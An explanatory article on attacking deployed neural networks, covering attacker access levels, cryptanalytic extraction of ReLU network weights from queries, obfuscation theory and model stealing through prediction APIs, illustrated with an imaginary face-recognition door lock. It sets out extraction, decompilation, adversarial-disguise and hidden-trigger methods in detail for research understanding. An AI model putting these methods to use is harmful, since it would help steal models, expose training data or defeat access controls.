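# Attacking deployed neural networks with physical access, remote access, or only the compiled binary

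## What an attacker can reach: the device, the interface or the program

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned in training. Once a company deploys a network in a web service, a phone app or a household device, outsiders can try to copy it, fool it or change it. How far they get depends on what they can reach. Some can only send the network inputs and read its answers, some hold the device it runs on, and some have only the compiled program that contains it. Most research on copying networks concerns cloud interfaces, or leaks such as timing and power use. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on protecting models inside phone apps, calls the extraction of models from devices "largely underexplored".

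An imaginary door lock with a camera can illustrate all of these cases. Such a lock is realistic. The chip maker NXP (2020) announced a face-recognition kit for entrances to hotels, public buildings and homes, built around a microcontroller (a small, cheap processor) at a total cost below ten dollars, and its *SLN-VIZNLC-IOT User Guide* (2023) describes a kit for smart locks. In the imaginary lock, software finds a face in the camera picture, a network turns the face into a list of numbers, and ordinary code compares that list with those of enrolled residents.

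### What ships when a network ships

A neural network is a series of mathematical steps called operators. For example, a convolution slides a small grid of weights over an image and takes a weighted sum at each position, and a ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A typical layer multiplies its input *a* by a matrix of weights *A*, adds a vector of biases *B* and applies a fixed non-linear function *g*, so its output is *g*(*Aa* + *B*). Training sets the entries of *A* and *B*, which are the network's parameters. The architecture consists of the operators, the dimensions of their inputs and outputs, their settings, and the connections between them. A convolution's settings are the size of its grid, the length of its steps and the padding at the image's edge. In many networks, some connections are shortcuts that carry a result past several operators.

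*DnD*, by Wu, Kim and colleagues, presented an early decompiler for neural networks, which turns a compiled network back into a high-level model description. The test networks ranged from 12 operators and about 6,000 parameters to 105 operators and 3.4 million parameters. A compiled program does not contain the learning rate or other training settings, so nobody can recover them from it.

There are three usual ways to deploy a network. With a hosted service, the company keeps the network on its own servers and customers send inputs over the internet. With interpreter-based deployment, the company ships a model file and a general program. The file lists the operators, their settings and the parameters, and the program reads it and calls a ready-made routine for each operator. With ahead-of-time compilation, a compiler such as TVM or Glow turns the network into specialised machine code before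 it ships, and no separate description of the network remains. Two convolutions with different grid sizes become two different functions. Wu and colleagues explain that compiled code is preferred on small devices because an interpreter uses space and time, and because a general routine cannot take advantage of dimensions known at compile time.

This choice affects how much a thief has to reconstruct. An unencrypted model file contains both the architecture and the parameters, which is partly why Wu and colleagues left interpreter-based programs out of their decompiler's scope. A program compiled ahead of time also contains the parameters, but as unlabelled numbers in memory, and the thief has to work out the architecture from loops and addresses.

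The shipped network may also differ from the one the company trained. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models*, distinguish the abstract model from its implementation on a given chip, because hardware limits may force the maker to store the weights at lower precision (quantisation). An attacker who copies the lock's network exactly may therefore not have an exact copy of the original.

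### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one, a claim of security is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. Attack results need a threat model too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that success rates from different threat models are not directly comparable. A 90 per cent success rate means little without knowing what information and access the attacker started with.

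For model extraction, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, set out a scale of goals. Write *O*(*x*) for the victim network's output on an input *x*, and *Ô*(*x*) for the copy's output. From weakest to strongest:

1. Task accuracy. The copy should give the correct answer as often as possible, whatever the victim would have answered.
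2. Fidelity. The copy should give the victim's answer, right or wrong, as often as possible on some chosen distribution of inputs.
3. Functional equivalence. *Ô*(*x*) = *O*(*x*) for every possible input, including inputs that no user would ever send.
4. Exact copy. The architecture and every single parameter are the same.

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the attacker wants the model itself, from reconnaissance, where the attacker uses a copy to prepare another attack. Suppose the lock's network confuses two sisters, one of whom lives in the house. A rival manufacturer who steals the network wants task accuracy, meaning correct answers, and would prefer a copy without that error. A burglar wants fidelity, meaning a copy that gives the same answers as the original, because the original's mistakes can be used to get in.

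They call exact extraction a strawman, and they are right about attackers limited to queries. If you double the weights and bias that feed a ReLU neuron and halve its outgoing weights, the network's outputs stay the same, so no query can distinguish the new network from the original. The most such an attacker can recover is a functionally equivalent network. But a shipped product stores the actual parameters in a file or a memory chip, and an attacker who reads them there has the exact network. The attacker's position thus determines which goals are possible, as well as how hard they are to achieve.

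Attackers often extract a model so that they can then fool it or alter it. To fool it, they use an adversarial example, an input altered, usually slightly, so that the network gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists control over a model's parameters as a separate capability. An attacker might use it to plant a hidden trigger, so that the lock otherwise works normally but opens for anyone wearing a certain badge. Carlini and colleagues also treat changes to the weights as outside the ordinary study of adversarial examples, because hardly any defence against those examples could survive an attacker who can change the weights.

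The terms white-box and black-box describe what an attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues use white-box for an attacker who knows the model and its parameters completely, and black-box for one who knows nothing of them but may have varying degrees of query access. NIST's stricter definition of white-box also requires knowledge of the training data. Someone who has read every weight out of a lock but has never seen the training photographs therefore falls into NIST's intermediate category, grey-box. Papers on extraction mostly use white-box in the looser sense of knowing the model's internals.

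Knowing the network's internals made an attack much more effective in an experiment by Wu and colleagues. They ran an image classifier on a microcontroller board and measured 88.4 per cent accuracy on 1,000 images. A white-box attack, computed on the network they had recovered from the board's program, cut accuracy to 11.4 per cent, while a black-box attack with perturbations of the same maximum size cut it to 57.3 per cent. The experiment compared the attacks on one small network and used one off-the-shelf black-box method, so the exact gap deserves little weight. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can evade classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries in typical cases, but an attacker can easily make that many only if the queries go unobserved.

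### The three positions

An attacker with remote access can only send inputs and read outputs, usually over a network. Much of what the attacker can do depends on how detailed those outputs are. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of detail, from only the label of the most likely class, through confidence scores for some or all classes, to the logits, the raw numbers from which the model computes its scores.

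An attacker with physical access holds the device and can measure, probe or disturb its hardware. Joud and colleagues assume that this attacker does not initially know the architecture or parameters, but can query the device and record power use or electromagnetic emissions from the target or a clone. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) review such measurements in *SoK* and report that published attacks generally assume proximity to a device without countermeasures, the ability to collect and analyse the recordings, and an identical device to practise on. These measurements are passive, but physical access also allows fault attacks, which induce errors in the computation.

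An attacker with binary access has the compiled program containing the network, but no source code or original model file. Wu and colleagues assume this access and give the example of copying a program out of an embedded device. How much binary access matters outside the laboratory depends on how often real attackers can get it.

| | Remote access | Physical access | Binary access |
|---|---|---|---|
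| What the attacker observes | Outputs (label, scores or logits) and response times | Outputs, power use, electromagnetic emissions, timing; on some devices also memory | Machine code and stored parameters; intermediate values too if the program runs |
| Work offline? | Only on a substitute trained from the answers | Yes, on the device or a clone | Yes |
| Limits on queries, logs | The provider can impose both | Only what the device itself enforces | None outside the program if it runs; no queries if it does not |
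| Equipment and skill | A computer, suitable inputs, knowledge of machine learning | Probe and recording equipment, often a second device, skill in signal analysis; much less if a debugging port is open | A computer, program-analysis tools, skill in reverse engineering |
| Can the attacker modify the model? | No | Possibly, in that device | In the attacker's own copy; a victim's copy needs a further route |

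In the last row, anyone with the lock's program can change its weights so that the network opens for strangers, but this altered copy is on the attacker's computer and doesn't affect the victim's door. To affect the door, the attacker has to get the copy onto the victim's lock, through the hardware or through a software update that the lock accepts.

A remote attacker gets little information from the lock. Locks of this type can have a network channel, and training slides from NXP show face data passing from a phone app to a door over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. But such a channel need not return any scores. If the attacker learns only whether the door opens, each attempt yields one bit. Showing a face to the camera at the door yields the same bit, but more slowly and in view of people nearby.

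An attacker who needs physical access can buy a lock of the same model instead of obtaining the victim's. Unless the maker gives each unit its own network, whatever the attacker learns from the purchased lock applies to every lock of that model. The purchased lock does not contain the residents' enrolled face data, however, so an attacker who wants to pass as a resident still needs something like a photograph of that person.

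An attacker with binary access has the lock's software, perhaps from a published update or from the memory of the purchased unit. Recovering the network from that software turns a black-box attack into a white-box one. The attacker can then compute a disguise on their own computer, discard the versions that fail there, and visit the door once. The disguise must still work under real lighting and in front of a real camera.

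### Borderline cases

"Physical" has a second meaning in this literature. NIST calls attacks "physically realizable" if they work in the world and not only on image files, such as printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition or black and white stickers on a road sign. The person wearing the frames changes the scene, and therefore the input, without handling the camera or the chip. Remote access requires only that ability to change the input. An attack on the lock with printed frames is therefore physical in NIST's sense but still remote, even if the attacker used a stolen binary to design the frames.

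A co-located attacker, whose access falls between remote and physical, runs software on the same machine or chip as the victim network. This software might be a second app on a phone or another customer's program in a data centre. Such an attacker cannot attach a probe, but can observe things a remote client cannot, such as traces of the victim's computation in a shared cache (fast memory close to the processor). Wu and colleagues object that attacks exploiting hardware leaks either recover only part of the model or require the attacker to run software on the same processor chip. An outsider cannot do that on a lock that runs only its own software, but could if the lock sends its pictures to a rented server.

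An attacker who can read a binary can't always run it, because the required chip may be missing or the program may be locked to its own device. Reading is enough for a decompiler like that of Wu and colleagues, which works out the formula that each piece of code computes without running the network on real inputs. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports the same kind of recovery for quantised networks. If the file does run, the attacker can also use every published method of remote extraction with unlimited queries, since no provider is counting or logging them. Fully decompiling a file that won't run gives the attacker the same freedom, because the recovered model runs on any computer. Encryption can prevent both reading and running for as long as the attacker has only the encrypted file, and Wu and colleagues exclude encrypted and obfuscated programs from their scope.

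An attacker can also use one kind of access to gain another. Wu and colleagues used physical access to copy the program out of the board through a debugging port. They then recovered the network by reading the binary, and fooled the board with altered images, which a remote attacker could have sent. A paper's label for its attacker may cover only one of these stages. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of models in mobile apps, assumes attackers with "physical access" to the phone, but these attackers take apart app packages and search memory without attaching a probe to the hardware.

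*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of extraction from devices, divides attacks into app-based, device-based, communication-based and model-based, as does *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026). It follows an invented attacker, Alice, as she tries to extract the model from a medical app. Alice first downloads and unpacks the app, but Bob, the defender, has encrypted the model file. She then runs the app and looks for the decrypted model in memory, but Bob has moved it into a trusted execution environment, a processor area that the phone's other software is not supposed to read. When she listens to the traffic between that area and the rest of the phone, Bob shuffles the data to make it useless to her. Finally, she uses the method found in most research on extracting cloud-based models. She sends queries and trains a substitute model on the answers, which Bob tries to spoil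 with misleading outputs.

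## Theory: what queries determine, and whether a program can hide its model

Training a substitute on a network's answers, as Alice finally does, gives a copy that usually agrees with the original. Cryptographers have also tried to recover the network's own weights from its answers to well-chosen queries. This is possible to a surprising degree for ReLU networks, and a function small enough to work through by hand shows why.

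### A function with two breaks

Take a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

*f*(*x*) = 2·max(0, *x* − 1) + 3·max(0, 2*x* − 6)

Below *x* = 1 both neurons output zero, so *f* is flat. Between 1 and 3 only the first neuron is active, so *f*(*x*) = 2*x* − 2, with slope 2. Above 3 both are active, so *f*(*x*) = 8*x* − 20, with slope 8. The graph therefore has three straight pieces, with breaks at 1 and 3.

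Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output changes linearly with its input. With thousands of inputs, the pieces become regions of a high-dimensional space. Where two regions meet, some neuron's ReLU receives exactly zero. Cryptographers call an input on such a border a critical point.

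Suppose an attacker can query *f* but cannot see the formula. The answers at 4 and 5 are 12 and 20, which gives the line 8*x* − 20. The answers at 2 and 2.5 are 2 and 3, which gives 2*x* − 2. These lines cross at *x* = 3, where both equal 4, and a query at 3 does return 4, so *f* has a break there. Had the attacker compared the steep piece with the flat one, the lines would have crossed at *x* = 2.5, where both equal 0. But *f* returns 3 at that point, so the attacker would have known that another break lies between those two pieces.

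At 3 the slope jumps by 6. The attacker now knows where the second neuron switches on and how much it adds to the slope, but not that the 6 is 3·2. The terms 3·max(0, 2*x* − 6) and 6·max(0, *x* − 3) have the same value for every *x*, so the attacker can't tell them apart with any number of queries. The program stores the 3, the 2 and the −6 separately, so anyone who reads it learns all three.

The previous section's example of doubling and halving a neuron's weights works the same way, with any positive factor *c*, because max(0, *cz*) = *c*·max(0, *z*). You can also list the neurons of a layer in any order, provided the next layer's weights follow the same order. A layer of *n* neurons has *n*! such orderings. All these networks fit every possible query equally well, which is why *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines the attacker's target as an equivalent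 network. (The argument assumes exact arithmetic. On a real chip, rescaling or reordering can change the last digits of an output through rounding.)

For most thieves, an equivalent network is as good as the original. The difference matters to someone who wants to overwrite particular weights in a victim's device, because the device stores them in one specific order and scale.

### From breaks to weights

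Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this geometry to build a working attack on multi-layer networks. They compare a network to a block cipher, an encryption method that alternates fixed public operations with operations that depend on a secret key. The ReLUs correspond to the public operations and the weights to the key. Cipher designers took decades to learn to resist attackers who choose their own inputs, while network designers aim for accuracy. Carlini et al. would therefore have found it "deeply surprising" if networks had resisted such attacks.

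In this attack, the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as input, and sees the raw output, which is computed in 64-bit arithmetic. The attack has four steps.

The attacker first searches for critical points by querying the network along a random straight line through the input space. The output along that line looks like the function in the worked example, but with more breaks. The attacker locates each break by finding where the pieces on either side intersect.

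The attacker then recovers the weights up to scale. Suppose the neuron at a break contributes 3·max(0, 2*x* + 4*y* − 6) to the output. From the critical point, the attacker takes a small step *ε* forwards and backwards along *x*, adds the two outputs, subtracts twice the output at the point itself, and divides by *ε*. Every neuron that stays on or stays off cancels out because its contribution is linear there, leaving 3·2 = 6. The same measurement along *y* gives 3·4 = 12, so the *y* weight is twice as large in magnitude as the *x* weight, regardless of the outgoing weight. A step along both inputs at once gives 18, which is 6 + 12, so the weights have the same sign. If they were 2 and −4, it would give 6. The bias follows because the neuron's input is zero at the critical point. Cryptographers call the result the neuron's signature, meaning its weights and bias up to one unknown multiplier.

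The size of that multiplier is harmless, but its sign is not. A neuron max(0, *z*) and its mirror image max(0, −*z*) break at the same place and by the same amount. In the worked function, jumps of 2 at 1 and 6 at 3 fit four networks, with these slopes:

- 0, 2, 8 (both neurons as written)
- −2, 0, 6 (the first reversed)
- −6, −4, 2 (the second reversed)
- −8, −6, 0 (both reversed)

One slope measurement determines a neuron's sign here, but the check is harder deep inside a network. If the layers do not grow wider, the attacker can often compute an input change that moves a single neuron to one side of zero. The output stays the same on the side where the neuron is off, which reveals the sign. This method fails when a layer is wider than its input, and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov then had to try combinations of signs. A layer with *n* neurons has 2^*n* combinations, so the work grows exponentially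 with the layer's width.

Finally, the attacker treats the remaining layers as a smaller network and repeats the procedure, which is possible because the recovered layer's output can now be computed for any input. About half the neurons in a layer are off at any given input, so a single critical point reveals only some of a deeper neuron's weights, and the attacker has to combine results from several points. The last layer has no ReLU after it, so ordinary equation-solving is enough to recover it.

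Rounding is the main practical obstacle. An error of about 10^-6 in the first layer grows to 10^-4 in the second, which can ruin the third. The 2020 attack refines the weights of an already known neuron by finding more of its critical points, which reduces the relative error from about 2^-15 to 2^-35 or better.

The 2020 paper measures success by (*ε*, *δ*)-functional equivalence, which means that two networks' outputs differ by at most *ε* on all but a fraction *δ* of the inputs. Its largest target was a digit-recognition network with 100,480 parameters and one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). The attack took less than an hour and 2^21.5 queries, about three million. Its worst-case error was about 2^-25 (3 × 10^-8), whereas an earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues on a network of the same shape had a worst-case error of about 34. The paper's deeper targets were much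 smaller. The largest with two hidden layers had 4,020 parameters, and the one with three had 1,110.

All of this depends on choosing the queries. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) recounts two older results that mark the limits. Fefferman proved in the 1990s that the complete set of outputs of a network with sigmoid neurons (smooth S-shaped functions) determines its architecture and weights, up to unavoidable symmetries, but he gave no practical way to compute them. Blum and Rivest showed in 1993 that if someone else picks the inputs, even deciding whether a three-neuron network fits the answers is NP-complete, meaning that no known efficient method always works.

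### Larger networks and less informative answers

The search for signs was the first bottleneck to be removed. In 2024, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, by Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, presented a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. The attacker computes the small input change that moves one chosen neuron the most, applies it in both directions at many critical points, and takes a majority vote on which side the neuron is active. The test network had about 1.25 million parameters and eight hidden layers.

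The million-parameter figure applies only to the sign step, because the paper took its signatures from the 2020 method and improved only the signs. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues describe a later attack by Foerster and colleagues that runs both steps together. That attack spent most of its time on signatures, and its targets had a few thousand parameters, with no more than 100 neurons in two hidden layers.

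All of these attacks need the raw output. Earlier papers had presented returning only a label as a defence, according to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024). That paper introduced the first attack of this line that needs only labels, but the attack took exponential time and handled only two-class networks with up to four neurons.

A variant of the worked function shows how labels alone can be enough to recover *f*. Suppose a network takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, and answers "above" if *y* is greater than *f*(*x*) and "below" otherwise. Each answer gives only one bit, but for any *x*, the attacker can vary *y* until the label flips, and that value of *y* is *f*(*x*). The border between the two labels is the graph of *f*, with its corners at 1 and 3. Only the overall scale of the final score stays hidden, because multiplying the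 score by five doesn't move the border.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues use the same idea in high dimensions. Their attacker finds a point on the border between two classes and follows the border until it bends. At this "dual point", some neuron is also at zero, so the attacker can use it in place of the critical points that raw outputs would have revealed. They report recovering all 935,370 parameters of an image classifier with four hidden layers on an ordinary server. They estimate that the attack of Chen and colleagues would have needed 2^256 steps. Their attack cannot recover a neuron that never affects the border, but they expect such neurons to be rare in normally trained networks.

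The claim that hard-label extraction takes polynomial time assumes that every neuron is on for half of the inputs and off for the other half. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that some neurons in trained networks are practically always on. In the worked function, suppose the network accepts only inputs between 2 and 5. The first neuron then never switches, so the break at 1 never appears and the attacker sees a straight line 2*x* − 2 plus one neuron's contribution. In a deep network, neurons like this add noise to the recovery of later layers, which can make the attack infeasible.

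Ito and colleagues propose recovering a network that is correct as long as those neurons stay on and the permanently inactive ones stay off. If *n* neurons are usually on and *m* are usually off, and each leaves its usual state with probability at most *ε*, the copy is correct with probability at least 1 − (*n* + *m*)*ε*. They call both their attack and the original "entirely theoretical", because both assume that the attacker can locate the relevant points without numerical error. That description is hard to reconcile with the reported experiment on 935,370 parameters. Until somebody repeats the experiment on an independently trained network, it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) continues the work on hard-label extraction.

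### Smooth activations and unknown architectures

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov considered the network's use of ReLUs their only fundamental assumption. Many current networks, including most language models, instead use activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which are shaped like a ReLU but round off the corner, so there is no break for the attack to find.

This turned out to be a weak protection. Such functions are nearly straight outside a narrow curved zone, which Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) exploit in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*. Their attack compares the straight stretches on either side of the zone and uses higher derivatives inside it. It covers GELU, SiLU, SELU and sigmoid, among others, and for several of these they find signatures easier to recover than for ReLU. The attack can also identify an unknown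 activation function. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, extend extraction to several more functions, from raw outputs and from labels, and suggest that mixing activation functions within a network may make it harder to extract.

Signs remain difficult to recover for smooth activation functions. If *s* is SiLU or GELU, then *s*(*z*) − *s*(−*z*) = *z*, so flipping the sign of a neuron's input changes the output only by a linear term, which other parts of the network can absorb. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) avoids this problem for gated blocks, a common component of language models. Each unit in such a block multiplies two branches, *s*(*a*·*x*) and *b*·*x*, where *a* and *b* are lists of weights. The attacker queries *x* and −*x*. For each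 unit, adding the two answers leaves (*a*·*x*)(*b*·*x*), which depends on the sign of *a*, while subtracting them leaves an expression that is the same for *a* and −*a*. The attacker can then treat finding *a* up to sign and finding its sign as separate problems.

But "isolated" in that title means that the attacker has to feed numbers directly into one block and read its output, which a customer typing text into a chatbot can't do. Someone running the program on their own computer perhaps could, but would usually find it easier to read the weights.

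Nearly all of this research also assumed that the attacker knows the architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for fully connected ReLU networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. The attacker tries layer sizes of one neuron, then two, then three and so on, and runs part of the existing attack for each size.

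The worked function shows how an attacker can detect a wrong guess about the number of neurons. An attacker who assumes one neuron can't fit the answers. One who assumes three, with an imaginary break at 5, solves for the slopes and gets 2, 6 and 0, where the zero marks a neuron that does not exist. In a deep network, such zeros appear in the signatures of the following layer, and counting them gives the true width. A second test uses the sign step, in which nudging one neuron to its inactive side leaves the output unchanged only if the attacker has found all of that layer's neurons. To know when to stop, the attacker checks whether a neuron has the same effect on the output at all of its critical points, which happens only in the last hidden layer.

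Shen and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested. The largest one in their table, a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, has about 55,000 parameters. Recovering it took 2^23 queries and 44 minutes with the sign test, or about two and a half hours by counting zeros. In three of the zero-counting experiments on smaller networks, they supplied the correct signs themselves, so those runs were not complete attacks. They left convolutional layers for later work, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses them.

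| Attack | Attacker sees | Largest network reported | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Raw output, 64-bit | 100,480 parameters, one hidden layer | Known architecture; exponential time for signs in wide layers |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Raw output, 64-bit | About 1.25 million parameters, eight hidden layers | Known architecture; new method for the signs only |
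| Chen and colleagues | Label, two classes | Four neurons, two hidden layers | Known architecture; exponential time |
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | Label | 935,370 parameters, four hidden layers | Known architecture; Ito and colleagues dispute the running time |
| Shen and colleagues | Raw output, 64-bit | About 55,000 parameters, two hidden layers | Fully connected ReLU networks only |

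The researchers ran these experiments on networks they controlled, not on a commercial service. The door lock from the previous section would violate most of the assumptions. Its camera does not accept arbitrary 64-bit numbers, and its answer is a single bit. Its weights are probably quantised, so the output changes in small jumps, and comparing outputs for nearly identical inputs reveals little. The assumptions about inputs and unlimited queries fit better when an attacker can run the program on their own computer but cannot easily read its code.

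### What ideal obfuscation would leave

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but is hard to understand. An ideal obfuscator would make the program a black box, meaning an attacker could efficiently learn nothing from its code that they couldn't also learn by sending it inputs. An attacker with the binary would then learn no more than one with unlimited query access. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov include this case in their threat model, which covers "obfuscated models made public" as well as online services.

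Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their proof uses two programs and two long random secrets, *α* and *β*. Program *C* returns *β* if its input is *α*, and zero otherwise. Program *D* takes another program as input, runs it on *α*, and returns 1 if the result is *β*.

Someone who can only query *C* has practically no chance of guessing *α*, so they can't distinguish *C* from a program that always returns zero. An attacker who has the code of both *C* and *D* can feed the code of *C* to *D* without understanding either program, however cleverly the code has been rewritten. *D* returns 1, which shows that *C* is not the zero program. The code reveals this when queries can't because code can serve as an input to another program. The full proof combines *C* and *D* into one program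 and deals with limits on the length of its input.

The theorem proves that some programs cannot be hidden, using programs built for that purpose. A neural network could compute the same functions, since it can compute AND as max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and NOT as 1 − *a* when *a* and *b* are bits. So no ideal obfuscator exists for every network that takes bits as input. But unlike those programs, a face recogniser does not take programs as input and run them, and the theorem leaves open whether a particular trained network can be hidden. Wee's *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (2005) shows, under a strong cryptographic assumption, how to hide a simple program that only checks its input against a stored password.

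Ideal obfuscation is easy but useless for any program whose function can be reconstructed from queries. The owner can publish the reconstruction, which by definition reveals nothing that queries would not. For the worked function, the owner would ship 6·max(0, *x* − 3) in place of 3·max(0, 2*x* − 6). This would hide the original 3 and 2, but a thief would still have a perfect copy of the function. The same is true of a small ReLU network that the attacks above can extract. Obfuscation could protect a network's function only where extraction by queries fails or is impractical.

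Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation, that can hold for all programs. If two programs have the same size and compute exactly the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed the first general candidate in 2013. Jain, Lin and Sahai's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) gives a construction based on assumptions that most cryptographers find plausible.

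For the worked function, this would hide whether the program came from 3·2 or 6·1, once the two versions have the same length. In a larger network, it would also hide the scale and order of neurons, provided the versions' outputs agree in every digit, which rounding can prevent. An attacker might still be able to extract an equivalent network from the code. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007) that an efficient obfuscator of this type leaks no more than any other program of the same size for the same function. This protects the network only if some program of that size hides it well, and nobody has shown that one does for a useful trained network.

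The known general constructions also slow a program down too much to be practical for a network with millions of parameters, especially on a ten-dollar lock. The obfuscators that developers use rename, rearrange and disguise code without a proof of this kind, so only tests can show how long they delay an attacker.

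## Experiments through a remote interface

Cryptanalytic extraction requires inputs that the attacker can set to many decimal places. An early attack on commercial prediction services worked with far less precise inputs because the models were much simpler than deep networks. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked Amazon Machine Learning and BigML, whose customers uploaded data, had a model trained on it, and then sent the model inputs through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The researchers trained the victim models themselves, in their own accounts and on public data, and learned the type of model mostly from the services' documentation.

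### Solving for the model

Amazon's service used logistic regression. Its two-class form multiplies each input by a weight, adds a bias, and turns the total *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Suppose the total is 2*x* − *y* + 1. An attacker who sends *x* = 0 and *y* = 0 gets back 0.731 and can reverse the formula to find *z* = 1, which is the bias. Sending *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 returns 0.953, or *z* = 3, so the weight of *x* is 2. Sending *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 returns 0.5, or *z* = 0, so the weight of *y* is −1. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough, regardless of the amount of training data. Extracting the two-class models that Tramèr and colleagues tested on their own computer took 41 queries on average.

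BigML sold access to decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the input. All inputs that reach the same end point, or leaf, get the same answer and confidence score, so the score usually identifies the leaf. The attacker changes one input value at a time and notes where the score changes, which reveals the tests.

Tramèr and colleagues copied a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds, for seven cents. Copying a credit-scoring decision tree on BigML took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes. Both copies gave the same outputs as the originals on every input tested.

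The researchers attacked neural networks only on their own computer. One network had 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters, and the attacker knew its architecture. The equations for such a network can't be solved directly, so the researchers adjusted the weights of a copy step by step until its scores matched those collected from the victim. With 2,225 queries, the copy gave the same answer as the victim on 98.7 per cent of test inputs, and with 11,125 queries, on 99.96 per cent.

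Stealing a model can also expose the people in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a face classifier that returned a probability for each of 40 people. They then searched the copy for the image it scored highest for each person, and recovered recognisable faces of all 40. They estimated that the same search through the interface would have taken about 800,000 queries.

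The obvious defence is to return less detailed scores. For multi-class logistic regression, rounding scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did much better than an attack using only labels. Removing the scores slowed theft but did not prevent it. For small neural networks, the attack using only labels reached 99.2 per cent agreement after 108,200 queries on average, whereas with full scores it had passed 99.9 per cent after 5,410.

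### Training a substitute

Solving for a network's parameters becomes impractical when there are millions of them and the attacker doesn't know the architecture. Attackers usually train a substitute instead. They collect inputs, send them to the victim network, record its outputs, and train a network of their own choice on these pairs. Engineers legitimately use the same procedure, called distillation, to make a small network imitate a large one.

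Scores are more useful than labels for this purpose. A copy trained on labels learns only that a photograph shows a cat, while one trained on scores of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "fox" also learns which animal the cat resembles. Distillation often increases the lower scores with a setting called temperature. A temperature of *T* raises each score to the power 1/*T* and scales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 1.5, the value that Jagielski and colleagues used, 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.81 and 0.19.

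The attacker usually lacks the victim's training data and has to find inputs elsewhere. One approach starts with a few real images and repeatedly makes small changes to them. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, copies made this way are much less accurate than others, because the method aims to find where the victim's answer changes. A less accurate copy can still be enough for an attacker who wants adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues describe a parallel project that accepted a copy with about 80 per cent agreement with the victim, and its adversarial examples still fooled the victim with high probability. Another approach generates artificial inputs and needs no real images, but *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that it takes millions of queries, compared with thousands for an attack that uses public photographs.

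*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) describes the best-known attack that uses public photographs to copy a model. It assumes the attacker does not know the victim's training data, its internals or what its outputs mean. Orekondy and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers of everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and signs of eye disease. The copy worked even when its architecture differed from the victim's, and they report that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API could cost as little as $30.

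According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), in which Atli and colleagues retested the attack, this attacker still needs a complete set of scores for every query and a publicly available pre-trained network to build the copy on. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, reports that the attack performed well in the retest, provided that victim and copy had both started from pre-trained networks. Two networks that share such a starting point have much in common before the first query, so part of the copy's success comes from the public pre-training and not from the victim.

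Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a standard attack. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of two black-box attacks and takes the attacker's images from a 20 per cent slice of the data set that also supplied the victim's training images. This makes stealing the model easier than it would be for an outsider with unrelated photographs.

### Accuracy and fidelity on a budget

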